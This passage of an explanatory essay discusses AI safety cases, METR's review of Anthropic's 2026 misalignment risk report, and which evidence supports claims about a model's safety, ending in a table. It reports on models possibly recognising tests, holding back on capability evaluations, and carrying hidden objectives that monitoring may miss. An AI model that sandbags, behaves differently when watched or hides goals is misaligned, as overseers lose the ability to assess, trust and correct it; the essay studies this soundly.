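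That evidence can form a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the server example, the argument might combine the test with backups, restricted permissions and human approval for deletions. The company would then need to show only that the other protections would usually block a wrong deletion or repair the damage, not that the agent never attempts one. Seth and Sankarapu reply that such controls limit the danger only while they work and don't establish what kind of model is behind them. Limiting the danger may still be enough for the company's decision.

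The two positions disagree more about what to do when a catastrophic risk depends on a model's hidden goals than about narrow tests. One possible answer is to argue that the model isn't capable enough to cause the catastrophe, whatever its goals.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Outside reviewers accepted a low-risk conclusion in October 2026 mainly on that basis. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues in eight claims that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that conflict with what their developers intended. The claims cover the models' ability to act covertly, the likelihood of undiscovered misalignment, and the safeguards that would limit the damage. As ai.rud.is notes, Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

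In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument on behalf of METR, a group that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk as of July 2026, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

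Anthropic rates undiscovered, severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally as "very unlikely". It gives four supporting claims, but takes two of them to show only that such misalignment is "unlikely" and the other two that it is "somewhat unlikely". Several weak reasons can justify a stronger conclusion if they are independent. But one of these claims rests on experience with earlier models and another on an assessment of the current ones. If both generations recognised that they were being tested, both claims would be weaker. Anthropic lists as a limitation that such recognition may be more common than it believes.

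The review was also limited. Jurkovic and colleagues, who describe it as relatively lightweight, based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They ran no new tests, so their agreement is an informed judgement about the report's argument.

An argument from limited capability needs an upper limit on what the model can do. This is hard to establish because a model that fails a task may lack the ability, but it may also have had unsuitable tools or held back. In June 2026, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5, one of the main models in Anthropic's report, 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit from the results. METR still judged, from all the available evidence, that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research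 projects lasting several weeks.

Such a judgement can also become outdated quickly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November with much greater access to Anthropic's data, again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it said those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. A more capable model would need a new argument, which would have to rely more on evidence about alignment.

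### What each claim needs

The table starts from a test in which the judge flagged nothing. Later claims in the table often depend on earlier ones, although a regression test can be useful without a representative sample.

| Claim | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The model did not fail these prompts | The judge's sensitivity on this model's replies and, for actions, a check of what actually changed |
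| The new version is no worse on these prompts | Paired results for both versions, the noise floor, and a tolerance set in advance |
| The model fails in fewer than 1% of similar uses | Enough independent prompts, drawn from a defined range of real uses |
| The result applies to this product | Tests with its actual tools, permissions and safeguards, and evidence that recognising the test doesn't change the model's behaviour |
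| The product resists attackers | Independent attack campaigns of stated skill and effort, using methods that succeed against products known to be vulnerable |
| The model is not capable of causing a given catastrophe | Tasks hard enough to set an upper limit, strong efforts to draw out its abilities, and evidence that it isn't holding back |
| The model has no hidden objective | Methods that reliably find planted objectives in blind trials, and evidence that they would also find naturally arising ones; no current method can confirm this claim |
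| The product is safe to deploy | Support for every claim above that the decision relies on, plus working controls, monitoring, an agreed level of acceptable risk, a named person responsible, and conditions for testing again |
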